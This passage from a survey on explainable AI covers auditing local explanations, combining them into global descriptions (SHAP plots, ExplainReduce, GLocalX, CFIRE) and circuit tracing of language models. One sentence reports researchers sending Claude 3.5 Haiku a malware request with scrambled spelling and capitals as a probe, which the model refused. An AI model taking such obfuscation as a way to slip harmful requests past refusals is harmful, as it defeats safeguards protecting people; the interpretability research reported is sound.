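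Their auditing method splits the inputs into two parts. For each input in one part, it finds the inputs in the other part that fall in the same region, and counts how often the surrogate disagrees with the model there. With γ = 10%, ε₁ = 10%, ε₂ = 5% and 95% confidence, the method checks about 134,000 explanations and requires about 56,000 other inputs in each region. If the smallest region contains 1% of inputs, collecting that many takes at least 5.6 million. These constants are very cautious, since 900 inputs are enough to estimate a local loss of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point. But the number of inputs still has to grow in proportion to 1/λ. Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound is

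1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²).

Checking only one or two inputs from each region may not be enough, even if the auditor combines evidence from many regions. For example, suppose the data fall into many boxes of equal size, and the explanation in each box is "the model always outputs yes here". With one model, the explanation is wrong for 5% of inputs in half of the boxes and for 15% in the other half. With another model, it is wrong for 10% of inputs in every box. If the threshold is 12%, the explainability loss is 50% for the first model and zero for the second. But an auditor who checked one input from each box would find errors in about 10% of them with either model, so could not tell which model it was.

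Two inputs from the same box help distinguish the models, because the chance that both are errors is 1.25% with the first model (the average of 0.25% and 2.25%) and 1% with the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof avoids this difference by using two longer lists of error rates. The lists have the same average, average square, average cube, and so on up to a high power, but different shares of rates above the threshold. The probability of any pattern of outputs in a box is a polynomial in that box's error rate, so its average is the same for both lists if the polynomial's degree is no higher than that power. The evidence is therefore exactly the same for both models until some box contains more inputs than the highest matching power.

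If there are about 1/λ boxes, two inputs will land in the same box after only about √(1/λ) inputs. Getting k inputs into one box takes roughly (1/λ)^(1 − 1/k), which approaches 1/λ as k grows. This leads to the lower bound. If ε is the larger of the two tolerances, an auditor with fewer than about

c / (ε·λ^(1 − 8ε))

inputs, where c is a small constant, will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. The theorem covers any data with at least one continuously distributed feature, and the explanations in it are as simple as they could be. It is a worst-case result, so some explainers with small regions may be easier to audit.

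For the model on three spheres in 30 dimensions, an auditor would need about 69 trillion inputs to expect even one other input to fall in the region of a reasonably accurate linear surrogate. The lower bound on the number of inputs is smaller because its constants are loose, but with tolerances of 1% it is still in the billions, more than any group of job applicants could collect.

Explanations that cover large regions are much easier to check. One anchor that Dasgupta and colleagues computed for a census record also applied to 1,690 records in their test data, and the model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them (98%). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that outsiders can audit anchors on tables with few features, but warn that an explainer could pass such an audit and still mislead people in other ways.

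### What access to the model changes

As a solution, they propose giving the auditor more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. They leave open exactly what access would be enough.

An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs doesn't have to wait a long time for real applicants to land in a small region. If an explanation has a local loss of 10% or more, the chance that it matches the model on all 29 random inputs from its region is less than 5%. An auditor could check 300 explanations this way with 8,700 runs of the model, however small the regions are. The test is strict, because an explanation with a local loss of only 1% would fail it about a quarter of the time, but more runs would fix that.

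This assumes that the auditor can generate realistic inputs in each region. Suppose an explanation says that the model approves everyone in a region, when it approves only those under 40. An auditor who has the weights can determine the age cutoff exactly. But the local loss is the share of real applicants in the region who are 40 or older, and the auditor can't get that number from the weights.

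Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, make this precise for explanations that give one output for a whole region, as anchors do. They ask how many labelled inputs it takes to learn the average output in each input's neighbourhood, with a small squared error on average. Two numbers determine the answer, and both count inputs that lie outside each other's neighbourhoods:

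- α₁ is the size of the largest such set on which the model could, as far as the auditor knows, produce any combination of outputs.
- α₂ is the size of the largest such set in which every input has a neighbour with the opposite output.

The number of inputs required is roughly proportional to α₁ + α₂. Learning is possible for every data distribution only if both are finite. For an auditor who knows the model completely, α₁ is zero, but α₂ can be large or infinite, because the auditor may still not know which inputs occur. Access to the model may still be a big improvement, because an auditor who can run it needs only data about applicants, without the company's decisions. If the model gives a single output throughout each region, α₂ is zero and no data are necessary.

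Tiny regions matter less here than in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds, because an average error gives little weight to rare inputs. If at most 1,000 inputs can all lie outside one another's neighbourhoods, then at most 2% of inputs can have a neighbourhood that contains less than one input in 100,000. But Bressan and colleagues also think their results support the earlier pessimism, because many small, separate regions in a high-dimensional space make both numbers large.

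Instead of sampling inputs, an auditor who has the network's weights could try to prove that an explanation holds throughout its region. This is difficult for neural networks because it is computationally hard to check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the output.

Access also doesn't help if the company shows the auditor a different model from the one it uses. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a partial solution for companies that want to keep their models secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed explanation method correctly on that model. This would stop a company from making explanations up, but a correctly computed LIME explanation can still fit the model badly.

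Knowing the type of model can reduce the number of queries much more. Yadav and colleagues show that one counterfactual explanation is enough to tell whether a linear classifier uses postcode. The explanation is the closest input that gets the opposite decision, and for a linear classifier it differs from the original input in the direction of the weights. If postcode is the same in both inputs, its weight is zero. For a decision tree, with the path to the leaf as the explanation, the number of queries grows at worst in proportion to the number of nodes. The type of explanation also matters, because auditing a linear classifier with anchors instead of counterfactuals can take about as many queries as auditing it with no explanations.

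Günther and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, even a perfectly computed explanation may reveal nothing new about a model's other predictions. If an auditor knows only that f is differentiable, learning its slope at x rules out no pattern of outputs at other inputs, and the same is true of any finite number of slopes. The test on 300 random inputs is consistent with this result because it bounds how common failures are without ruling one out at any particular new input. Slopes become informative about nearby inputs once the auditor also knows limits on how steep f can be and how sharply it can bend.

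## Combining local explanations into a global description

If a bank explains 10,000 of its model's decisions, nobody will read all the explanations. To turn them into a description of the whole model, the bank can average them, which is the simplest method but loses the most information, or it can pick out a few or merge them into broader rules.

### What averages hide

For the product f = x1·x2, with both features spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the local surrogate at (a, b) is b·x1 + a·x2 − ab. Positive and negative values cancel, so both slopes and the constant average zero over all inputs. Every surrogate is accurate near its own input, but their average is the constant 0, which suggests that neither feature has any effect.

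Signed SHAP values also cancel. They measure departures from the model's average output, so if the features are independent, each feature's values average zero for any model. People therefore usually average the absolute values and plot one bar per feature. For the product, each feature's SHAP value is x1·x2/2 at every input. The absolute values of x1 and x2 both average ½, so each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

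The linear function 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 has the same bar chart as the product. Its SHAP value for x1 is 0.25·x1, which has a mean absolute value of 0.25 × ½ = 1/8, and the same holds for x2. But raising x1 always raises the output of the linear function, while it lowers the product half the time. Explaining more inputs would measure the two bars more precisely, but the chart still wouldn't distinguish the two functions.

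A bar also combines the size of an effect and the number of people it affects into one number. Suppose a risk model adds 1 to the score of the one person in 100 who has an abnormal test result. The test's SHAP value is 0.99 for that person and −0.01 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is about 0.02. A feature that adds 0.04 to the scores of half the people has a bar of the same height, though a doctor would care far more about the test.

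### Plotting every explanation

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, kept the individual SHAP values and plotted them. Their models were large collections of decision trees, for which they had found a fast algorithm that computes SHAP values exactly. One model used 79 features of 14,407 people to predict the risk of death over 20 years of follow-up. For each feature, they drew one dot per person, placed according to that person's SHAP value. The plots for many medical tests had long tails, which meant that the test had little effect on the predicted risk for most people and a large effect for a few. These rare large effects always raised the risk because, according to Lundberg and colleagues, there are more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

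Another of their plots shows a feature's SHAP value against the feature's value. Many people in the data had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but their SHAP values for blood pressure differed because high blood pressure early in life raised the model's predicted risk more than high blood pressure late in life. The dots at 180 therefore spread out vertically, which a bar chart would not have shown.

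The product and the linear function are easy to tell apart in the same plot. At x1 = 0.8, the SHAP value of x1 is always 0.2 for the linear function, but ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 for the product, depending on x2. If we colour the dots by x2, those with the same colour lie on a straight line with a slope of x2/2, and a careful reader could work out from this that f multiplies its inputs. The bar chart uses the same SHAP values as the plot, but loses this information by averaging them.

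Colouring by one other feature stops working when three features interact. For x1·x2·x3, the SHAP value of x1 is a third of the product. Its sign depends on x3 as well as x2, so dots with positive and negative x2 would be mixed together. Even checking every pair is a lot of work, because 79 features make 3,081 pairs.

Lundberg and colleagues also split each SHAP value into a main effect, which belongs to the feature alone, and the feature's share of its interactions with each other feature. At (0.8, 0.5), the whole output of the product, 0.4, is an interaction, and both main effects are zero. The function 0.25·x1 + 0.4·x2 has the same output and ordinary SHAP values at this input, but both its main effects are 0.2 and it has no interaction. Splitting the SHAP values at this one input is therefore enough to tell the two functions apart. In the mortality model, the split showed that the difference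 in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60. That pattern was hard to see in the ordinary SHAP values because being male raised the risk at every age.

Plotting individual explanations over time can also reveal changes in a model's input data. In a simulated deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. But when they used SHAP to divide the error among the features and plotted the share due to one of those rooms over time, the swap was obvious.

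Computing this many explanations takes more effort for neural networks. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that explaining their kidney-disease data with methods that work on any model would have taken almost two days of processor time, and over three years with interactions included. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in 2026, describes three packages that compute attributions for neural networks, analyse them across a whole dataset and display the results.

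### When SHAP values recover the whole model

For one large class of models, SHAP values contain the whole function in a readable form. In a generalised additive model, each feature has its own curve, and the output is the sum of the curves and a constant:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The curves can have any shape, but no feature can change the effect of another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the SHAP values of such a model trace its curves exactly. When feature i joins a group of fixed features, only its own term changes, from its average to its value at x. The change is the same whichever features are already in the group, so averaging over all orders leaves it alone:

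φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of fᵢ).

For an additive model, a few explanations can determine the output for many inputs. Suppose the model has 30 features, and we explain ten inputs, no two of which share a value for any feature. This gives ten points on each feature's curve. Adding one point from each curve to the model's average output gives the exact output for any of the 10³⁰ combinations of these values.

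All this depends on knowing that the model is additive. Günther and colleagues' result, that slopes at a finite number of inputs rule out nothing elsewhere, applies to an auditor who doesn't know this. SHAP values offer a partial check. If two people have the same income but different SHAP values for income, the model is not additive. If every feature's SHAP value depended only on that feature, at every possible input, the model would have to be additive, because the SHAP values and the average output always sum to f(x). In a plot, the dots would form a thin curve with no vertical spread. A sample of inputs can't prove there is no spread anywhere, but it can show that any exceptions are rare.

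The theorem holds even for correlated features if SHAP lets the other features vary independently of the fixed ones. If SHAP uses conditional averages instead, the features have to be independent. For example, suppose f = x1, x2 always equals x1 in the data, and both average zero. Knowing either feature then determines the output, so conditional SHAP gives each a value of x1/2. The plot for x2 therefore shows a rising line, even though f ignores x2.

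Bordt and von Luxburg tested the theorem on an additive model trained on US travel data, approximating the SHAP values with the standard method. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including at its sudden steps.

When features do interact, the curves get mixed up with other terms. Bordt and von Luxburg write any function as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. The SHAP value of feature i is then

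φᵢ = fᵢ + ½·(its pair terms) + ⅓·(its triple terms) + …,

because each feature gets an equal share of every term it takes part in. A feature can even have a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel out.

Reporting the interactions separately fixes this. If a model's interactions involve at most n features at a time, explanations that include terms for up to n features recover the model exactly. But 30 features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and interactions among many features are hard to measure. For a checkerboard pattern in seven features, Bordt and von Luxburg could reliably detect the seven-way interaction, but even a million samples were not enough to estimate it precisely.

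A model with many interactions can still be easy to describe. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to an input and predicts their most common label. That description explains the classifier fairly well. Expressing the classifier as a sum of terms required very high-order interactions in tests, so the sum would be a terrible explanation.

### Picking a few explanations to read

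A user can read a few well-chosen explanations instead of a summary of them all. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose them, called submodular pick, in the paper that introduced LIME. It scores each feature's importance as the square root of its total absolute weight across all the explanations. It then repeatedly selects the explanation that adds the most total importance from features not yet in the selection.

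One test of submodular pick used pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data, though one was at least five percentage points worse on new data. The forests had learned to use artificial features that were informative only in the training and validation data. A simulated user looked for these features in a handful of explanations and rejected the forest that relied on them more. With only a few explanations, the user chose the better forest much more often when submodular pick selected the explanations than when they were selected at random.

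Ribeiro and colleagues also tested submodular pick with people, showing them six explanations of up to six words each for two text classifiers. One classifier had higher accuracy on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower accuracy on web pages from outside the dataset (57.3% against 69.0%). Submodular pick greatly improved people's ability to choose the classifier that worked better on the web pages.

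Both experiments reward the user for seeing as many suspicious features as possible, which is close to what submodular pick maximises. Submodular pick can do badly at showing how a model uses its features. For the product function, the surrogate at (0.8, 0.5) has slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, so it includes both features. The surrogate at (−0.8, −0.5) has slopes of −0.5 and −0.8, but submodular pick ignores signs and would treat it as redundant. The method is better suited to text, because each explanation contains only a few of the thousands of words that might matter.

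In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) instead choose surrogates by the inputs they cover. Each surrogate applies within a ball around its own input. The user sets a limit on the number of surrogates and a minimum fidelity that each one must reach in its ball. An integer program, a type of optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then looks for the selection that covers the most inputs. To enforce a minimum of 90%, the program adds 0.1 to a surrogate's total for each input in its ball that it gets right, subtracts 0.9 for each one it gets wrong, and requires that the total not be negative.

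In tests on medical data, the method reached 90% fidelity on models with more than two classes, while covering 40% to 50% of the inputs. Existing global surrogates covered every input but had only 70% fidelity. The global surrogates therefore reproduced more of the model's outputs overall, 70% compared with at most about 45%. But the local surrogates are more reliable on the inputs they cover, and a user can tell which inputs those are. Allowing more surrogates would extend the coverage but lengthen the description.

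### Five surrogates instead of 500

*ExplainReduce* drops the balls and asks directly which surrogates work for which inputs. The method starts with a few hundred local surrogates and tries every one of them on every input in the dataset. The results form a loss matrix, with

Lᵢⱼ = the error of surrogate i on input j.

Most of these surrogates were fitted far from most of the inputs, but some may still be accurate there. If the user allows an error of up to ε, the coverage of a proxy set S is the share of inputs j for which at least one surrogate i in S has Lᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

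Finding the best proxy set of a given size is NP-hard, so the method is greedy. It takes the surrogate that covers the most inputs, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. This can miss the best set. Suppose surrogate A covers inputs 1 to 3, B covers inputs 4 to 6, and C covers inputs 2 to 5. If the set is limited to two surrogates, the greedy method starts with C and covers only five inputs, while A and B together cover all six.

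However, the greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size. Suppose the best five surrogates cover a share M of the inputs. At any step, adding all five would close the gap between M and the coverage so far, so adding at least one of them would close a fifth or more of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, which leaves at most 80% of the gap. After five steps, at most 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of M is missing, so the greedy set covers at least 67% of what the best set covers. For larger sets, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The guarantee is relative to the best set, so if the best five surrogates cover only 40% of the inputs, the greedy five are guaranteed to cover only 27%.

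The same argument works for reducing the average loss instead of increasing the coverage, and the recommended version weights the two equally. In practice, the results were close to the optimum.

*ExplainReduce* reports tests on twelve datasets, six for regression and six for classification, with several kinds of model and several ways of making the local surrogates. On most datasets, about five proxies matched the model on new inputs roughly as well as all 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. Using more than five made little difference. Five may sometimes do better than 500 because a surrogate fitted to a single input picks up some noise, while each surrogate in the proxy set fits many inputs well.

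On a synthetic dataset of four clusters, each with its own linear rule, the method recovered four proxies close to the true rules. Another test used a random forest trained to tell whether a spray of particles in a collider came from a quark or a gluon. The coefficients of its four proxies agreed with what physicists expect, for example that wider sprays are more likely to come from gluons.

These results show that many local explanations are redundant, at least for the models and datasets tested. They also fit the earlier covering argument that the number of surrogates needed depends on where the function bends and where the data lie.

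### Which surrogate applies to a new input

A proxy set, like the list of exact explanations for the folding network, lacks a rule for finding the surrogate that applies to a new input. For example, the function f(x) = |x| has two local surrogates, x and −x, and the missing rule is "use x when x is positive and −x otherwise".

The rule for choosing between proxies is short for |x|, but for other models it can contain all the information about the model. For any model that outputs yes or no, a proxy set of "always yes" and "always no" has 100% coverage and zero loss, because one of the two is right for each input. For a model that outputs probabilities, one of the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is always within 0.1 of the output. Such a proxy set would look excellent in a loss matrix, but it would be the same set for every model.

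LIME and similar methods usually produce surrogates that contain more than a constant. But coverage has this weakness for any proxy set, because it counts the best surrogate for each input, and finding the best one requires the model's output. *ExplainReduce* assigns surrogates this way during training. For a new input, it uses the surrogate assigned to the nearest training input.

The tests on new inputs are therefore much better evidence than the coverage figures, but the nearest-neighbour rule could account for part of the results. If the only proxies were "always yes" and "always no", the rule would copy the model's answer for the most similar training input, which may often be right. Comparing the actual proxies with this baseline would show how much the surrogates themselves contribute.

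The nearest-neighbour rule can also do harm. On the Adult census dataset, a single linear model fitted to all the data matched the neural network better on new people than even the full sets of local surrogates did. Yet this linear model was within the allowed error for only about 60% of people, and the local surrogates had better coverage and a lower error on the training data. We would expect this if the sets contained good surrogates for most people but the rule often picked the wrong one. Ordinary distance is a crude guide for census records because it puts a year of age and a change of occupation on the same scale. The surrogates may also have overfitted the inputs they came from.

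Even when the nearest-neighbour rule works well, people can't read it. Five linear formulas fit on a page, but the rule for choosing between them consists of all the training inputs and a distance measure. *ExplainReduce* acknowledges that the method does not account for where in the data each proxy applies, and suggests arranging the inputs on a map so that those with the same proxy form continuous regions. A bank could also train a small decision tree to choose the proxy, but it would then have to measure fidelity using the tree's choices, including the mistakes.

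### Merging rules

Rule-based explanations avoid part of this problem because each rule specifies where it applies, and they can also be combined using logic. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports an early attempt that merged about 600 local rules into about 50 with similar fidelity. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea into a full method.

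GLocalX starts with one rule for each explained input. It repeatedly takes the two sets of rules that cover the most similar groups of inputs and tries to merge them. If two rules give the same outcome, it joins them by widening the conditions they share and dropping the others. If they give different outcomes, it keeps the more faithful rule and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. It accepts a merge only if this improves a score that rises with fidelity and falls with rule length. Finally, it discards the least faithful rules.

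Joining rules can produce claims that none of the local explanations supported. Suppose one rule is "reject applicants with no savings who are under 30", and another is "reject applicants with no savings and debts above 10,000". The only condition they share is having no savings, so the joined rule is "reject applicants with no savings". That rule covers a 50-year-old with no savings and no debts, whom neither original rule covered. GLocalX checks each merge against a batch of data, so it can catch the mistake if the batch contains enough people like this.

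Setzu and colleagues compared the merged rules with the full collection of local rules and with a small decision tree fitted directly to the model's outputs. The table gives the share of new inputs on which each agreed with the model, followed by the number of rules.

| Model explained | GLocalX | All local rules | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.908 (28) |
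| Reoffending, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.627 (1,515) | 0.780 (30) |
| Reoffending, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.886 (30) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.836 (28) |
| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.766 (210) | 0.796 (28) |

Using every local rule gave the longest and least faithful description in all five rows. GLocalX also did worse with more rules on the income network, where its fidelity was 0.872 with 53 rules and 0.911 with only the best ten. Adding rules can make a description less faithful because poor local rules can override better ones.

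GLocalX compared less favorably with the decision tree, which used no local explanations. Of the eight models that Setzu and colleagues tested, each method was more faithful for four. GLocalX usually needed far fewer rules, though they tended to be longer. If a bank only wants a short imitation of its model, it may not need to explain individual decisions first.

Merged rules can still conflict. When several rules apply, GLocalX uses the most accurate one, and when none applies, it predicts the most common outcome. One of its descriptions of the reoffending model has six rules. For a 30-year-old man with one previous offence, a light charge, no time in prison and no history of reoffending, one rule predicts that he will not reoffend and three predict that he will. A reader would have to know how accurate each rule is to work out the prediction. These accuracies are much easier to supply than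 a list of all the training inputs, but needing them means that the rules can't be interpreted one at a time.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) starts from attributions instead of rules, so it works with LIME, SHAP and other attribution methods. For each class, it finds groups of features that are often important together. It then draws the smallest box that contains the inputs sharing such a group, and splits the box if it includes too many inputs from other classes. Finally, it greedily picks a small number of boxes that cover the class. The attributions determine only which features a box may use. Their signs and sizes aren't used after that, and the limits of the box come from the data and the model's outputs.

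CFIRE was tested on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because networks with the same accuracy can be harder or easier to explain. With the same number of rules, CFIRE did better on average than a global selection of anchors on 13 of the datasets. With no limit on the number of anchors, the selection did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, but it used up to three times as many rules.

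Because each box is as small as possible, CFIRE's rules do not extend past the inputs used to build them. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, CFIRE produced two rules. One predicts that people who had given between 250 and 4,250 cubic centimetres of blood would not donate. The other predicts that people who had given between 1,250 and 8,500, and had last donated one to four months earlier, would. Someone who has given 9,000 fits neither rule and gets no prediction. Someone who has given 2,000 and last donated three months ago fits both, and Müller and colleagues again use the more accurate rule.

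## Prompt-by-prompt explanations of language models

The surrogates in the previous sections imitate a model's outputs. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic, explains one input at a time, as LIME does, but its surrogates imitate the steps inside a language model. Its explanations are therefore meant to describe mechanisms. If the model used the same steps for many prompts, a few explanations could account for much of what it does.

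### Building a surrogate for one prompt

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. In most layers, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

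Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of units called features. Each feature reads a token's list x at one layer and has the activation

a = JumpReLU(e · x),

where e · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. An active feature contributes to the estimated output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. Training pushes these estimates towards the real MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

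The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active on an average token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the same figure for prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In this form, the substitute is a global surrogate because it is the same for every prompt.

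To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues adapt the substitute to one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the numbers it uses to rescale its activations, and hold these values fixed. At every layer and token, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. If an MLP outputs 5 and the estimate is 4.4, they add a constant 0.6. The resulting local replacement model exactly reproduces all the original's outputs on that prompt.

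With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. If the set of active features is fixed too, the whole model becomes linear around that prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. An attribution graph shows the contributions. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is

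A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight between the two on this prompt. If a_s is 3 and w is 0.5, then s contributes 1.5 to t.

For example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". In the original model, reversing the sign of the features for one word weakened the features for that word's first letter, as the graph predicts.

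A complete graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find most interesting. This diagram doesn't retain the exact match of the full local replacement model.

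### Why an exact match is weak evidence

The corrections guarantee an exact match no matter how bad the transcoder is. For example, if every feature stayed at zero, the corrections would equal the MLP outputs.

Suppose a layer computes x², and x is 3 on the prompt, so the output is 9. One substitute computes 4x, which gives 12 and needs a correction of −3. Another computes −4x, which gives −12 and needs a correction of 21. With these corrections, both return 9. If x rises to 3.1 and the corrections stay fixed, the original returns 9.61, the first substitute returns 9.4 and the second returns 8.6, so the second moves in the wrong direction.

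Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which slightly overstates what the model guarantees. A first-order Taylor approximation of x² at 3 is 6x − 9, which matches both the value and the slope. The corrections guarantee only the value, so experiments have to test whether the local replacement model responds correctly to even a small change.

A surrogate can match a model's output but reach it by different steps. For example, given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model answers "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues first explained this with ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer each. Features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, so its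 graph was shorter and easier to read but did not show the reinforcement. If the research model does work by reinforcement, the shorter graph shows the wrong mechanism.

The corrections can also hide a mismatch between the transcoder and the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested this by changing a single fact stored in a language model's weights and then explaining the edited model with the old transcoder. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to a correction. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step. On prompts about the edited fact, the typical replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. The corrections had absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent, so comparing outputs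 alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

In the worst cases, corrections make up almost the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, which have no inputs of their own, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

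### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Better evidence comes from changing something inside the original model and checking whether the graph predicts the result. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly.

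Some of this agreement is almost automatic. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment also holds attention fixed and the weight from A to B comes from the original model. The effect on C is the informative part.

A stricter test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the real change. This is close to the minimum possible for a cosine of 0.8, which is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the size of the change was also roughly right.

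After that, the models diverged. Errors can compound here because each layer works on the results of the layer before, which isn't the case when surrogates are joined across inputs. If each layer turned the change by the same angle in a fresh random direction, the cosine would be about 0.8ⁿ after n layers, or 0.51 after three layers and 0.33 after five. This is only an illustration, but Ameisen and colleagues did find that the direction of the change became gradually less accurate over the layers, while errors in its size could become enormous. Larger transcoders, which match the original's outputs more often, were no better at reproducing these changes and sometimes slightly worse.

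Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. Their tests usually confirmed the main steps in their examples, but the tests were coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once and used the layer where the effect was largest. To change the output, they often had to push features to several times their usual strength in the opposite direction.

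### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the reason for them, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model copied from that word instead of another.

A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this missing part. Each layer's attention consists of several heads. A head scores every earlier token and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. Before normalisation, each score is the dot product of two vectors, one from the token that receives the information and one from the token that supplies it. If both vectors are sums of features, the score can be multiplied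 out into one term for each pair of features.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the scores of a chosen set of heads, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph had shown only that the model answered "B" because of the letter B. The new analysis showed that the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct.

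These additions explain more about each prompt, but they don't make the explanation more general. To trace individual attention heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which find features in a layer's activations without imitating the MLPs. Effects that pass through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the explanation may be more closely tied to one prompt. The researchers also don't expect a head to play only the role they found for it in an example. Since tokens compete for attention, a full account would also have to explain why a head didn't attend to the other tokens, which people still have to work out by hand.

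### Connections that hold for every prompt

LIME fits new coefficients for every input, but circuit tracing uses the same transcoder for every prompt. Some of the connections between its features are therefore the same everywhere. If feature s writes the vector d(ℓ) to layer ℓ, and feature t reads with the weights e at a later layer, their virtual weight is

V = (sum of d(ℓ) over the layers from s up to t) · e.

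On a particular prompt, the direct contribution of feature s to feature t is the virtual weight V between them times the activation of s. A table of all the virtual weights could, in principle, describe how features interact on every prompt, except for those interactions that go through attention.

The main obstacle is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that a space can't hold more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap. For example, if three features are represented by arrows of length 1 spread evenly around a circle, each pair is 120 degrees apart and has a dot product of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated.

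With millions of features, many virtual weights are accidents of this kind. They do no harm if the two features are never active together, but they make the table hard to read. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear link to games. They also examined about 150 million tokens of text and found that a significant share of even the extremely large positive weights connected features that were never active together.

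They tried to filter out these accidents by multiplying each virtual weight by

E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t],

the average activation of s, counting tokens in proportion to how active t is. Suppose one connection has a virtual weight of 5 but its two features are never active together. Its filtered weight is 0. Another has a virtual weight of only 0.1, but s has an average activation of 20 when t is active. Its filtered weight is 2. After this filtering, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

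The second connection also shows a drawback of the filter, since a tiny weight can rank near the top if its two features are often strongly active together. The filter misses inhibition too, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the filtered weight is zero. Unlike the original weights, the filtered weights depend on the inputs, since a different sample of text would give different averages.

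### Addition and the word "during"

Ameisen and colleagues' attempt at global weights worked best for addition. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense without further filtering.

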